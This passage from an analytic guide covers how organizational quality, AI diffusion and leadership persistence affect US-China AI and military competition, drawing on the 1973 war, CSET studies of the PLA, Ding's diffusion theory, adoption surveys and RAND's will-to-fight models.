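tanks over the whole war. The Arab armies repaired very few, so their 4,500 stayed close to 4,500. The writer Stewart Brand, in *Maintenance*, reports that Israel lost 840 tanks to battle damage against Egypt and returned half of them to the fight. With r at one half, Israel's 2,100 tanks were worth 4,200, nearly equal to the other side's. Chinese military analysts, whom he also quotes, put the share at 80 percent, which would make the figure 10,500. An average of three returns gives 8,400.

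The higher figures are probably too high, because the war lasted less than three weeks and repairs take time. Isegoria's *Lessons from the Arab-Israeli War* (2014) quotes the American general William DePuy as saying that Israel put more tanks through its workshops than it had owned at the start of the war, but that would include ordinary breakdowns. Even at the lowest figure, most of the Arab advantage in tanks disappears.

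Brand draws on writers who blame Arab culture. In one of their stories, American trainers in Egypt handed out newly translated manuals to tank crews, and the company commander promptly collected them because being the only person who understood the equipment gave him prestige. But when Israeli aircraft bombed the bridges over the Suez Canal, Egyptian engineers repaired them so fast that the raids achieved little. The engineers served in the same army as the tank crews, but they had rehearsed the crossing for years because their leaders cared about it. Priorities and training explain the difference better than culture does.

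Marshall's analysts then looked at Soviet repairs and found a similar weakness. Soviet conscripts served two or three years and could do few repairs, so units sent broken parts to distant depots. The Soviet air force bought six engines for every engine position on its aircraft, while the Americans bought one and a quarter. Soviet planners evidently knew about the problem and bought spare engines to get around it, but this would have been hard to sustain in a long war. In May 1976 RAND held a workshop for Marshall on why rivals get different results from the same technology. One paper compared how the bureaucracies of three navies adopted aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s.

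### Who gets the chips

For a laboratory, the closest thing to force employment is deciding who gets the chips and when to drop a failing project. Meta shows how much this can matter. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, about twelve times the number of chips that SemiAnalysis credited to DeepSeek. Yet Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, did no better than DeepSeek's V3 on many tests, and Meta held back the largest version. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend videos and place advertisements, so the ratio exaggerates the waste. Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers behind the first Llama paper, Business Insider reported in May 2025.

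Google's problem was that it split its researchers and chips between two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until April 2023. Jeff Dean, now its chief scientist, later recalled writing a memo that called this division stupid. Google merged the two, and its Gemini models have since joined the leaders. An organization's performance can change within a couple of years, as it did with Saddam's army.

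Chinese companies allocate their own chips too, but the state increasingly limits which ones they may use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. The failed attempt described earlier helped delay R2 past its planned May launch, though slow preparation of training data also contributed. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. Such orders delay developers by months now, but they also give Huawei customers who find and fix faults in its products. They therefore justify lowering an estimate for next year much more than one for 2031.

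Local governments scatter resources further, as the idle data centers showed. Xi Jinping complained about this in July 2025, when he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His complaint suggests that Beijing knows about the waste and has trouble stopping it. The waste does little harm to the leading developers.

InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that China had restricted foreign trips by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission, even for short trips. Officials had grown more worried after Meta bought the Chinese-founded company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing forced Meta to undo. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules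 that let the authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving the country.

These controls keep know-how from leaving China and also from entering it. Li, a researcher at a Singapore institute, says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), "What stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the practical knowledge that people carry with them and rarely write down. DeepSeek would lose less than most because its researchers largely trained in China. The controls may also backfire, since Bloomberg expects some ambitious engineers to leave early in their careers, before the limits apply to them. The United States has raised barriers of its own, including a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers that President Trump announced in September 2025. It relies on foreign researchers more than China does, so its barriers could harm it more.

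A measured lag already includes all these losses, so an analyst who adds two months to it for bad management counts the losses from bad management twice. Evidence about organizations helps the analyst judge whether the lag will grow or shrink.

### What Chinese experts say about the PLA

No one can test the PLA on a held-out benchmark as they would an AI model, so evidence about its organization matters more. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Sam Bresnick, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely examines the 59 that discuss obstacles. Researchers at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry researchers 16 and civilian academics 12. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

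| Obstacle | What the Chinese authors reported |
|---|---|
| Trust | Commanders cannot see why a system recommends an action, and deceptive inputs can fool it |
| Data | Some records exist only on paper, units share little, and exercises lack the intensity of combat |
| Network security | An enemy could corrupt training data or take over a system without anyone noticing |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors trail the best foreign ones and struggle to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters |
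| Communications | Links carry too little drone video, jamming cuts them, and underwater links barely work |
| Standards | Developers build systems separately, so the systems do not work together |
| Testing | Agreed methods are few, and no test can cover every situation in a war |

Bresnick warned against taking the articles at face value. Many authors had no access to secret programs, and those who did could not write about them. Censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also counted recommendations as signs of a weakness, which is reasonable but may misread some ordinary advice. His search paired AI with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence", so it probably missed articles on supply and personnel. He also left out what the authors wrote about staffing and operational concepts, which bears most directly on organization.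 He noted that the US military seems to struggle with trust, data and networks as well.

The articles predate ChatGPT's influence, and most also predate the American chip controls of October 2022. Open-weight language models have since given the PLA capable software for reading documents and drafting plans without requiring much data of its own, but they don't improve a weak sonar or restore a jammed radio link. In April 2024 China also split up the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created a separate Information Support Force to run the networks. That reform addresses the complaints about networks and standards, but it is only evidence that China intends to fix those problems.

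The Communist Party's control of command has changed less. In most PLA units a commander and a political commissar share responsibility, and a party committee makes the important decisions. Since about 2015 PLA newspapers have also criticized the "five incapables", meaning some officers' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that shortens a decision from an hour to a minute helps little if a committee still has to meet. Senior leaders may instead like AI because it lets them depend less on junior officers they do not trust. Either way, PLA officers show far less initiative than the modern system requires.

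The purges have reached the top of China's military. China replaced both leaders of its Rocket Force in July 2023. The party expelled two former defense ministers in June 2024 and nine senior officers in October 2025, including Wang Houbin, whom Xi had picked to clean up the Rocket Force. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff. Of the six officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, the head of discipline, remained.

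If the corruption charges behind the purges are true, removing the culprits should improve the PLA in time. But the army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority, which is a charge of disloyalty. Both men were among the few senior officers with combat experience, and promotion for loyalty is the first of the practices that Talmadge linked to failure in battle. The purges also give officers a strong reason not to report a new system's failure, which would make the falsified readiness data worse. Still, the purges have not stopped the PLA from carrying out operations it has practiced. It held a large exercise around Taiwan in late December 2025, two months after the nine expulsions.

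### The same test for the United States

American institutions have different problems. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one.

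The nineteen-day withdrawal probably did little harm to Anthropic's ability to build models, because it was short compared with a lead of four to seven months and the order did not undo any training. It matters more to users, since any company or agency that had built its defenses on either model had to find a substitute at once and now has reason to expect that this could happen again. A Chinese open-weight model, by contrast, stays on its users' machines whatever Beijing decides. The analyst can nearly ignore the withdrawal when assessing the contest for the best model, but it could be decisive in a cyber crisis that lasts three weeks.

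The Chinese state interferes with its best companies too. InternetUA says Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

The Pentagon is also slow to buy. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2025 that major weapons programs took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 to get around such delays and field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but the program had delivered only hundreds by then. The dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, which began because the company would not lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, added another obstacle.

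President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Brown, in February 2025, and the head of the Navy lost her post the same day. Dismissed American officers retire and may criticize the government, whereas Chinese ones face prison. The American dismissals are therefore less likely to frighten subordinates into hiding bad news, but an analyst in Beijing would be right to watch whether they continue.

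### When dysfunction should lower an estimate

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best reason to hesitate before using this evidence to rate a rival lower. Stalin's government had starved millions of peasants and killed many of its best officers, yet it tested a bomb years before American analysts expected one.

The bomb project was unlike the rest of the Soviet economy. Beria, Stalin's police chief, could take people and materials from any ministry. His scientists had a proven design to copy, and nobody could fake the explosion. Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 had similar advantages. According to *Taking a Look under the Hood*, a case study from the Association of the United States Army, Egyptian leaders knew that their forces were weak in maintenance and planned around it. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) describes the crossing as part of a limited offensive for political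 effect. The crossing succeeded. On October 14 the Egyptians departed from their plan and attacked across open desert. They lost 265 tanks, while Israel lost 40 and soon repaired all but six of them.

Narrow projects can fail as well. The Soviet Union did not approve a moon landing until 1964, and rival design bureaus fought over it. Its chief rocket designer and its chief engine designer refused to work together. Engineers never fired the thirty engines of the first stage together on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The moon rocket was as famous as the bomb, but the project had no one like Beria in charge and no proven design.

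Suppose a task succeeds only if every organization involved does its part, and each independently does so 98 percent of the time in a well-run state and 90 percent of the time in a troubled one. The chance of success then falls with each added organization, and it falls proportionally faster in the troubled state.

| Organizations needed | Chance of success, well-run state | Chance of success, troubled state |
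|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 3 | 94 percent | 73 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent | 35 percent |

With one organization the two states are almost equal, and with ten the troubled state usually fails. Practice changes this. If the troubled state can try the ten-part task three times and needs only one success, its chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 73 percent

An army may get only one attempt at an invasion, whereas a laboratory can repeat a failed training run. The figures are invented, and they hold only if failures are independent, which they would not be if a purge frightened every headquarters at once.

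An analyst should keep an estimate unchanged when one protected organization can do the job, can practice or copy it beforehand, and will face a test that nobody can fake. The analyst should lower the estimate when many organizations have to improvise together, and lower it most when they get only one attempt.

| Task | Who has to cooperate | Chance to practice | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a frontier model | One company | Repeated runs with clear scores | None beyond the measured lag |
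| State hackers use a model to break into a network | One small unit | Good, on copies of the target | None |
| China replaces Nvidia's chips | Dozens of suppliers | Repeated, with measurable yields | Lower for the next few years, less after that |
| The PLA tracks ships through jamming during a blockade | Navy, air force, satellite and network units | Partial, since no exercise reproduces the enemy | Lower, with a wider range |
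| American hospitals and power companies repair newly found flaws | Thousands of owners | Some, but few owners practice | Lower |

How much to lower an estimate is a matter of judgment. Judging by the 1973 repair figures, organization can change the worth of a force by a factor of two or more, and the Gulf War forecasts were off by more than that. For a task like the blockade, an analyst might halve the central estimate but keep the original figure inside the range, in case the rival has quietly fixed the problem as Saddam did.

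### Signs to check

Organizations change, so the analyst needs signs to check every few months. The best signs are hard to fake and would look different if the judgment were wrong.

| Sign | Suggests an organization that copes | Suggests one that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Time from delivery of chips to a model trained on them | Months | A year or more, or no model |
| Orders to use domestic hardware | Exemptions for the leading developers | Developers quietly training abroad |
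| Departures from a laboratory | Successors release on schedule | Whole teams leave and releases slip |
| Senior military posts | Quick replacement by officers with operational experience | Long vacancies, or replacements who also fall |
| Exercises | The opposing team sometimes wins, and reports admit it | Every exercise succeeds |
| Military AI | Ordinary units use it without the manufacturer's staff | Only showcase units use it |
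| Government orders to AI companies | Published rules and advance notice | Sudden withdrawals without stated criteria |

If complaints about data, sensors and standards disappear from Chinese military journals, the PLA may have solved those problems, or censors may have suppressed the complaints. After a purge, censorship is more likely, unless foreign navies and air forces watching PLA exercises also see ships and aircraft sharing information they could not share before.

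## Estimate how fast AI spreads into the economy and the military

A well-run laboratory can build a model within months, but hospitals, factories and army brigades take years to change how they work because of it. A country where they change slowly may gain little from having built the model first. Scholars studied this spread of technology into ordinary use, called diffusion, long before AI became important, so the analyst can start with their theories and then turn to the figures.

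### Why wide use can matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding set out the best-known theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving for decades, work in most industries and make other inventions more useful. Many earlier writers thought power went to whichever country dominated the newest fast-growing industry.

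Ding draws his evidence from three industrial revolutions. He told ChinaTalk that the first was driven by the slower spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy, rather than by the cotton mills that histories often feature. In the late nineteenth century the United States became the leading economy because factories of many kinds adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, even though Germany had the star chemists. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers in more industries, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

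Productivity gains take a long time to arrive. American power stations began selling electricity in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories. They supplied more than half by about 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and changed nothing else. Productivity rose later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

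Ding thinks countries adopt a new technology quickly when they train large numbers of ordinary engineers in it. In industrial Britain, mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and in the computer age American universities created computer science degrees. Top scientists matter less, because a factory needs someone who can make a known technique work there.

By this standard China looks weaker than its inventions suggest, a gap Ding calls a diffusion deficit. On the measures he selected from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China ranked about 14th on average for innovation but about 47th for diffusion. American companies' use of cloud computing in 2018 was more than double that of Chinese companies. He also found 159 universities in the United States, and 29 in China, with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also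 points to regulatory obstacles.

The Soviet Union was also slow to spread new technology through its economy. Its steelworks were among the first to cast steel continuously, in the 1950s, but in the mid-1980s they made only about a seventh of their steel that way, while Japan made about nine-tenths. An analyst who judged the Soviet economy by its inventions would have overrated it.

Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The argument therefore helps in judging which country's economy will gain most over ten years, but hardly helps in judging who could attack a power grid within a year.

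### What the critics get right

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the book's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a fair guess by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. The objection matters less for AI, which programmers, doctors and soldiers already use. Drezner also says the book leaves out politics, although people who lose out from adoption may resist it.

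Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding's book does not specify in advance which kinds of training institution work, so a reader can call a country's institutions good simply because the technology spread there. Ding accepts that it does not. An analyst who borrows the theory should therefore choose indicators, such as the number of universities teaching AI engineering, before measuring how far AI has spread, and keep to them even if the results are surprising.

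David Kang doubts the Japanese case. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it needed twice the output per person to match the American economy, while China needs only about a quarter. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. But those two figures can't be in the same prices. With a little under half the population,

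0.85 × 0.47 ≈ 0.40

so Japan's total output was only about 40 percent of America's at the prices that give 85 percent per person. The 71 percent reflects a very strong yen. Kang has the better of this exchange, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States is weak evidence for the theory.

Kang also notes that Ding's own book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising productivity. China could hardly have achieved that without adopting foreign technology on a huge scale. Its deficit in spreading technology may be narrower than Ding suggests, and lie mostly in business software.

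The historian Victor Seow asks how a state would know that a technology has spread, given that large technical systems look tidier from a distance than they are. Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how spread is measured.

### What the surveys count

Microsoft publishes the most convenient comparison, an estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI, based partly on data sent by more than a billion Windows computers. An earlier edition put the United States at 26.3 percent and China at 15.4 percent, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The American share then rose to 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and to 33.0 percent in the second, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United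 States ranked 21st in the world in both quarters. MediaPost covered the second quarter under the headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), although the American share had grown by 1.7 percentage points.

Chinese official figures are far higher than Microsoft's. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, up by 266 million in six months (Taipei Times, 2025). That is about 37 percent of China's population. Microsoft's 15.4 percent, applied to roughly 970 million people of working age, gives only about 150 million users. The two counts for 2025 differ more than threefold, and China is either ahead of the United States or far behind it depending on which one is used.

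The CNNIC and Microsoft figures differ because they count different things. CNNIC surveys people aged six and over and asks whether they have used a generative AI product, so someone who tried a chatbot a few times counts as much as someone who works with one all day. Microsoft counts only use of selected AI websites and apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that this leaves out AI built into other software, and that coverage of parts of China is thin. Many Chinese people use AI inside phone apps they already have for messaging or shopping, so Microsoft probably undercounts them. CNNIC probably overstates serious use, and it belongs to a state that has made AI adoption a national goal.

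According to The Wire China, the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, although these counts miss much of the use of downloaded open-weight models.

Some writers measure AI use by counting tokens instead of people. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a Shanghai university, uses a total of 140 trillion tokens a day for China. Google alone reported 1.3 quadrillion a month in October 2025, or about 42 trillion a day, though that covers its users worldwide. A program that repeatedly checks its own work can use more tokens than an office full of people asking questions, so a token total measures how much work the computers are doing and gives little evidence of what anyone gained.

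Counts of firms that use AI are just as sensitive to definitions. The US Census Bureau used to ask companies whether they used AI in producing goods or services. Late in 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share saying yes rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent. A real increase of that size might have taken a year. Before comparing two national figures, the analyst should find the exact question behind each one, and trust a trend only while the question stays the same.

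### China's targets

China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets the targets of the policy known as AI Plus. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document does not define what these are percentages of. Its list of smart devices includes cars, phones, computers, household appliances and wearables, so households buying new phones may help to meet the targets without any change in how people work.

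Neither Microsoft's percentage nor CNNIC's can therefore show how close China is to 70 percent. Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that vague targets are normal in such documents, which are meant to tell local officials and companies what Beijing will reward. A later plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated, is a little more concrete and calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models. Officials will still have to decide what "deep" means, and they will report on their own success.

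### Does China adopt faster?

Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan as saying that "China is running a different kind of race", referring to its bet on widespread use of AI. Many people now assume that China is winning that race.

Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, consider applications the strongest part of Chinese AI and point to robotaxis, automated factory inspection and hospital triage. Local governments can create customers as well as subsidize suppliers. According to Harvard's D3, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring the company's robots into the local car industry. China also had 470 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States, though most industrial robots repeat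 fixed movements and need little AI.

The evidence from ordinary companies is weaker. Sheehan cites a finding that Chinese state firms and local governments, which rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, were using them in "shallow, narrow, and slow" ways. He also doubts that the old method of spreading technology still works. After earlier plans, local governments spent freely and private investors followed. Since then, local governments' income from land sales has fallen, and private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a factory's production process also takes skilled people and a lot of time, unlike connecting a restaurant to a payment app.

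Sheehan also gives the opposite case. The richest cities still have money, and most AI companies work there. A signal from Beijing can free officials to permit things they would otherwise block. According to China Innovation Watch, 38 percent of Chinese AI venture capital in 2025 went to robotics.

Speed is also easy to misjudge from a short period. CNNIC counted 266 million new users in the first half of 2025, after the excitement over DeepSeek's R1. Its count for December 2025 was 602 million, so China added only about 87 million in the second half. Extending the first half's growth would have given a December total of about 780 million.

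China probably adopts AI faster where the state is the customer, or where AI comes built into a machine or a phone app. The United States probably adopts it faster in office work and software, where companies already keep their data in the cloud. No survey asks companies in both countries the same question about how much of their work depends on AI, so the evidence doesn't show which country is faster overall.

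### What cheap open-weight models change

Ding based his case for a deficit partly on China's slow move to the cloud, but open-weight models let companies skip that step by running AI on their own servers. *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, by sinocities, reports from interviews that Chinese companies prefer this and generally forbid staff to put private data into any cloud AI system, Chinese or American.

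Low prices also help AI spread. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both scored 47 on the same index of ability in January 2026, but a million tokens cost $1.20 from Moonshot and $4.81 from OpenAI. Luong expects cheap models to spread through Chinese factories and produce data that developers can use to improve the next models. American rivals would find this data hard to copy, but the argument assumes that factories will share it, and companies that don't trust cloud providers may not.

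Open weights help less with the shortage of skills. A company that runs its own model has to maintain it, and Kong and Li note that uneven staff and facilities make this harder. AI itself could ease the shortage, since a model that writes and repairs software does some of the work of the engineers Ding says a country must train. Wei and Solingen similarly ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion. If it does, the number of engineers will matter less than it did for electricity or computers, and those earlier technologies will be a poorer guide to how fast AI spreads.

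Other countries can adopt open-weight models just as quickly as China can, so open weights don't favor China alone. Beijing could keep more of the benefit at home by closing China's best models, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on them. Chinese developers said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

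### Why some armies adopt and others don't

Armies don't face competitors every day as companies do, so the spread of innovations among them needs its own theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost, which falls if civilian buyers share it, and on how much an armed force has to change its recruiting, training and doctrine. Such change is hardest for old organizations that define their purpose narrowly and rarely experiment.

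Aircraft carriers were expensive and required major changes in navies. Britain commissioned the first one with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in September 1918. But earlier that year the government had given control of naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain it until 1939. Many admirals had made their careers in battleships and valued aircraft mainly for scouting and directing the guns. The American and Japanese navies kept their own airmen and gave them more influence. In December 1941, Japan sent six carriers and about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. The Soviet Union built dozens of nuclear submarines but did not get its first full-size carrier to sea until the Cold War was ending.

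Military uses of AI can be placed on the same two scales. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Cost | Change required | Who adopts, on Horowitz's theory | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | Almost everyone, quickly | A downloaded model that summarizes documents |
| High | Small | Rich states | A leading model running on the military's own chips |
| Low | Large | New or flexible forces | Cheap drones that find targets themselves |
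| High | Large | Very few | A network linking every service's sensors and weapons |

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in 2018 and expected commercial AI to spread quickly among militaries, so owning the algorithms would not give any country a long lead. He expected lasting differences to come from how well each force reorganized. Access to a good model is therefore a poor measure of military adoption.

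### What the PLA has asked for

Most of what outsiders know about AI adoption in the PLA comes from its public purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. It finds that the PLA is interested in AI for every kind of warfare. Many of the requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, partly to make up for what the PLA sees as weaknesses in its officers.

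Most of the requests had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA seems to be buying many prototypes to see what works, a sensible approach that the Pentagon has struggled to follow. But many requests required a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest companies.

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers the suppliers, using 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research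 institutes, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Some surely have state ties that they don't report, but the PLA clearly buys from well beyond its traditional suppliers.

The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The 2,090 notices that stated a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. By comparison, in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on a single contract, for the Maven Smart System, by $795 million. The Pentagon may not spend up to that ceiling, and the Chinese total excludes secret contracts, so these figures are a poor guide to the two militaries' overall budgets. They do show that the published Chinese contracts are mostly for experiments.

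### Why a request is not a fielded system

A request is evidence that the PLA wants something, and often that it doesn't have it yet. Before soldiers can rely on a requested system, a supplier has to win the contract and deliver a working prototype. The PLA then has to test it under realistic conditions, buy it in quantity, train units to use it and maintain it. The system for controlling 80 aircraft could fail at any of these steps, especially given the poor communications links that Chinese experts complain about.

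Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give a reliable success rate, because the requests include early notices of intent and price inquiries, several of which may concern one purchase, and the PLA doesn't publish every award. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell to what extent the PLA is successfully adopting these tools. Outsiders can't easily recheck the requests, because they are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

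Repeat business is better evidence of adoption. Only 338 of the 1,560 organizations that won a contract won a second one within the two years, even with subsidiaries' contracts credited to their parent companies. That fits a military still trying things out. Orders for maintenance, training courses for ordinary units, and a second, larger purchase of the same product would point to real use.

Maven shows how long the process can take. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps started building exercises around it in 2020. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. An analyst in Beijing could have misjudged Maven by expecting the effect years too early, based only on the 2017 announcement, or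 by dismissing the project as a prototype.

### Adding model lag and adoption time

A state's position in use depends on when it gets a capable model and how long its people then take to adopt it. Call the leader in models A and the follower B, and let adoption time mean the months between the first capable model at home and the point when half the intended users rely on it. Then

B's lag in use = B's model lag + B's adoption time − A's adoption time

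Suppose B's models are eight months behind, and adoption takes 24 months in A and 12 in B:

8 + 12 − 24 = −4

B is four months ahead in using AI, though it never led in models. This estimate assumes that B waits for its own model, that the task requires equally capable models in both countries, and that "relying on" a model means the same thing in each.

How much four months are worth depends on the stage of adoption. Suppose the share of users follows the usual S-shaped curve and takes about 22 months to climb from 10 to 90 percent:

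share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.2 × (months − midpoint)))

Half of B's users rely on the model by month 20, and half of A's by month 24. In month 22 the shares are about 60 percent for B and 40 percent for A. By month 48 both are above 99 percent, and B keeps its lead only if it is also quicker to adopt whatever comes next.

The same two states can rank differently on other tasks. These figures are invented too.

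| Task | B's model lag | A's adoption time | B's adoption time | B's position in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service in ordinary firms | 8 months | 24 months | 12 months | 4 months ahead |
| The same, if A's best models are open-weight | 0 | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months ahead |
| Break-ins by one hacking unit | 8 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months behind |
| Targeting across several armed services | 8 months | 60 months | 72 months | 20 months behind |

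A small hacking unit in either country adopts a new model almost at once, so the gap between the two countries' units depends almost entirely on how far one country's models lag the other's. Adopting AI for targeting across several military services takes years, so an eight-month model lag is a minor part of the total delay.

The analyst knows how far Chinese models lag American ones much better than how the two countries' adoption times differ. If the lag is between four and eight months, and China's advantage in adopting some civilian use of AI is between zero and two years, then China could be anywhere from eight months behind to twenty months ahead in that use. Another benchmark would barely narrow that range, but it would shrink a great deal if a few thousand companies in each country answered the same question about their daily work.

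## Judge how hard the leadership will push and for how long

A country may need years to put AI to wide use, and its leaders can stop paying for the effort in that time because of a recession, a scandal or a run of bad results. Any forecast of a rival's position in five years therefore depends on an assumption about how long its leaders will persist. Military analysts study the same problem in wars under the name "will to fight", and they have often misjudged it.

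### RAND's two models

In 2018 a research team working for the US Army published two models of will to fight, one for soldiers and one for governments. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) defines soldiers' will to fight as "the disposition and decision to fight, act, or persevere when ...". RAND (2018) defines a government's will to fight as the determination to keep up operations for some objective even when success looks less likely or the sacrifices grow.

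The soldiers' model has 29 factors and 61 subfactors at five levels: the individual, the unit, the organization, the state and society. Examples include a soldier's wish for revenge, trust within a squad and corruption in the army. An analyst rates each factor, for instance from 1 to 20, and writes down the evidence. In *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, Connable (2022) recommends a scale with no middle value because analysts are tempted to choose the middle. Supplies of food and ammunition can change during a battle, so he wants analysts to check them more often than a state's political culture.

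To build RAND's model of governments' will to fight, six researchers coded 103 books, articles and reports, considered 42 variables and kept 15. Some are factors that drive a government's decisions, such as the stakes. Others are contexts, background conditions that change slowly, such as the type of government. The rest are mechanisms, the tools leaders use to strengthen or weaken will, such as propaganda. A government with strong will accepts sacrifices, adapts its strategy when events go badly, and takes risks. The researchers compare each government with its opponent because every government has the will to fight until it stops, so the reasoning would otherwise be circular.

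*National Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three grades of will. Germany's will was unconditional in the Second World War, when it fought on whatever happened. In the First World War it was conditional, and it gave way once the elite and the public concluded that the army could not win. Argentina's will was weak in the Falklands War of 1982, which its military rulers ended after a few sharp defeats.

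The same researchers explored the 15 variables in historical cases. They started with a standard academic list of wars and dropped 339 that began before 1914 and 62 between non-state groups, leaving 253. They then picked wars with plenty of English-language histories and sought a mix of governments and of strong and weak will. The 15 case studies include France in both world wars, the two Vietnams, and Russia in Chechnya. For each case, the team answered 87 questions and judged the national variables at the beginning, middle and end of the war.

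In these cases, stakes and popular support influenced the will to fight most often, and economic leverage and military capabilities least often. The stakes could change during a war. Iranians fought hard against Iraq while they were defending their own territory. Once they had driven the Iraqis out and the aim became removing Saddam Hussein, more of them doubted that the war was worth fighting.

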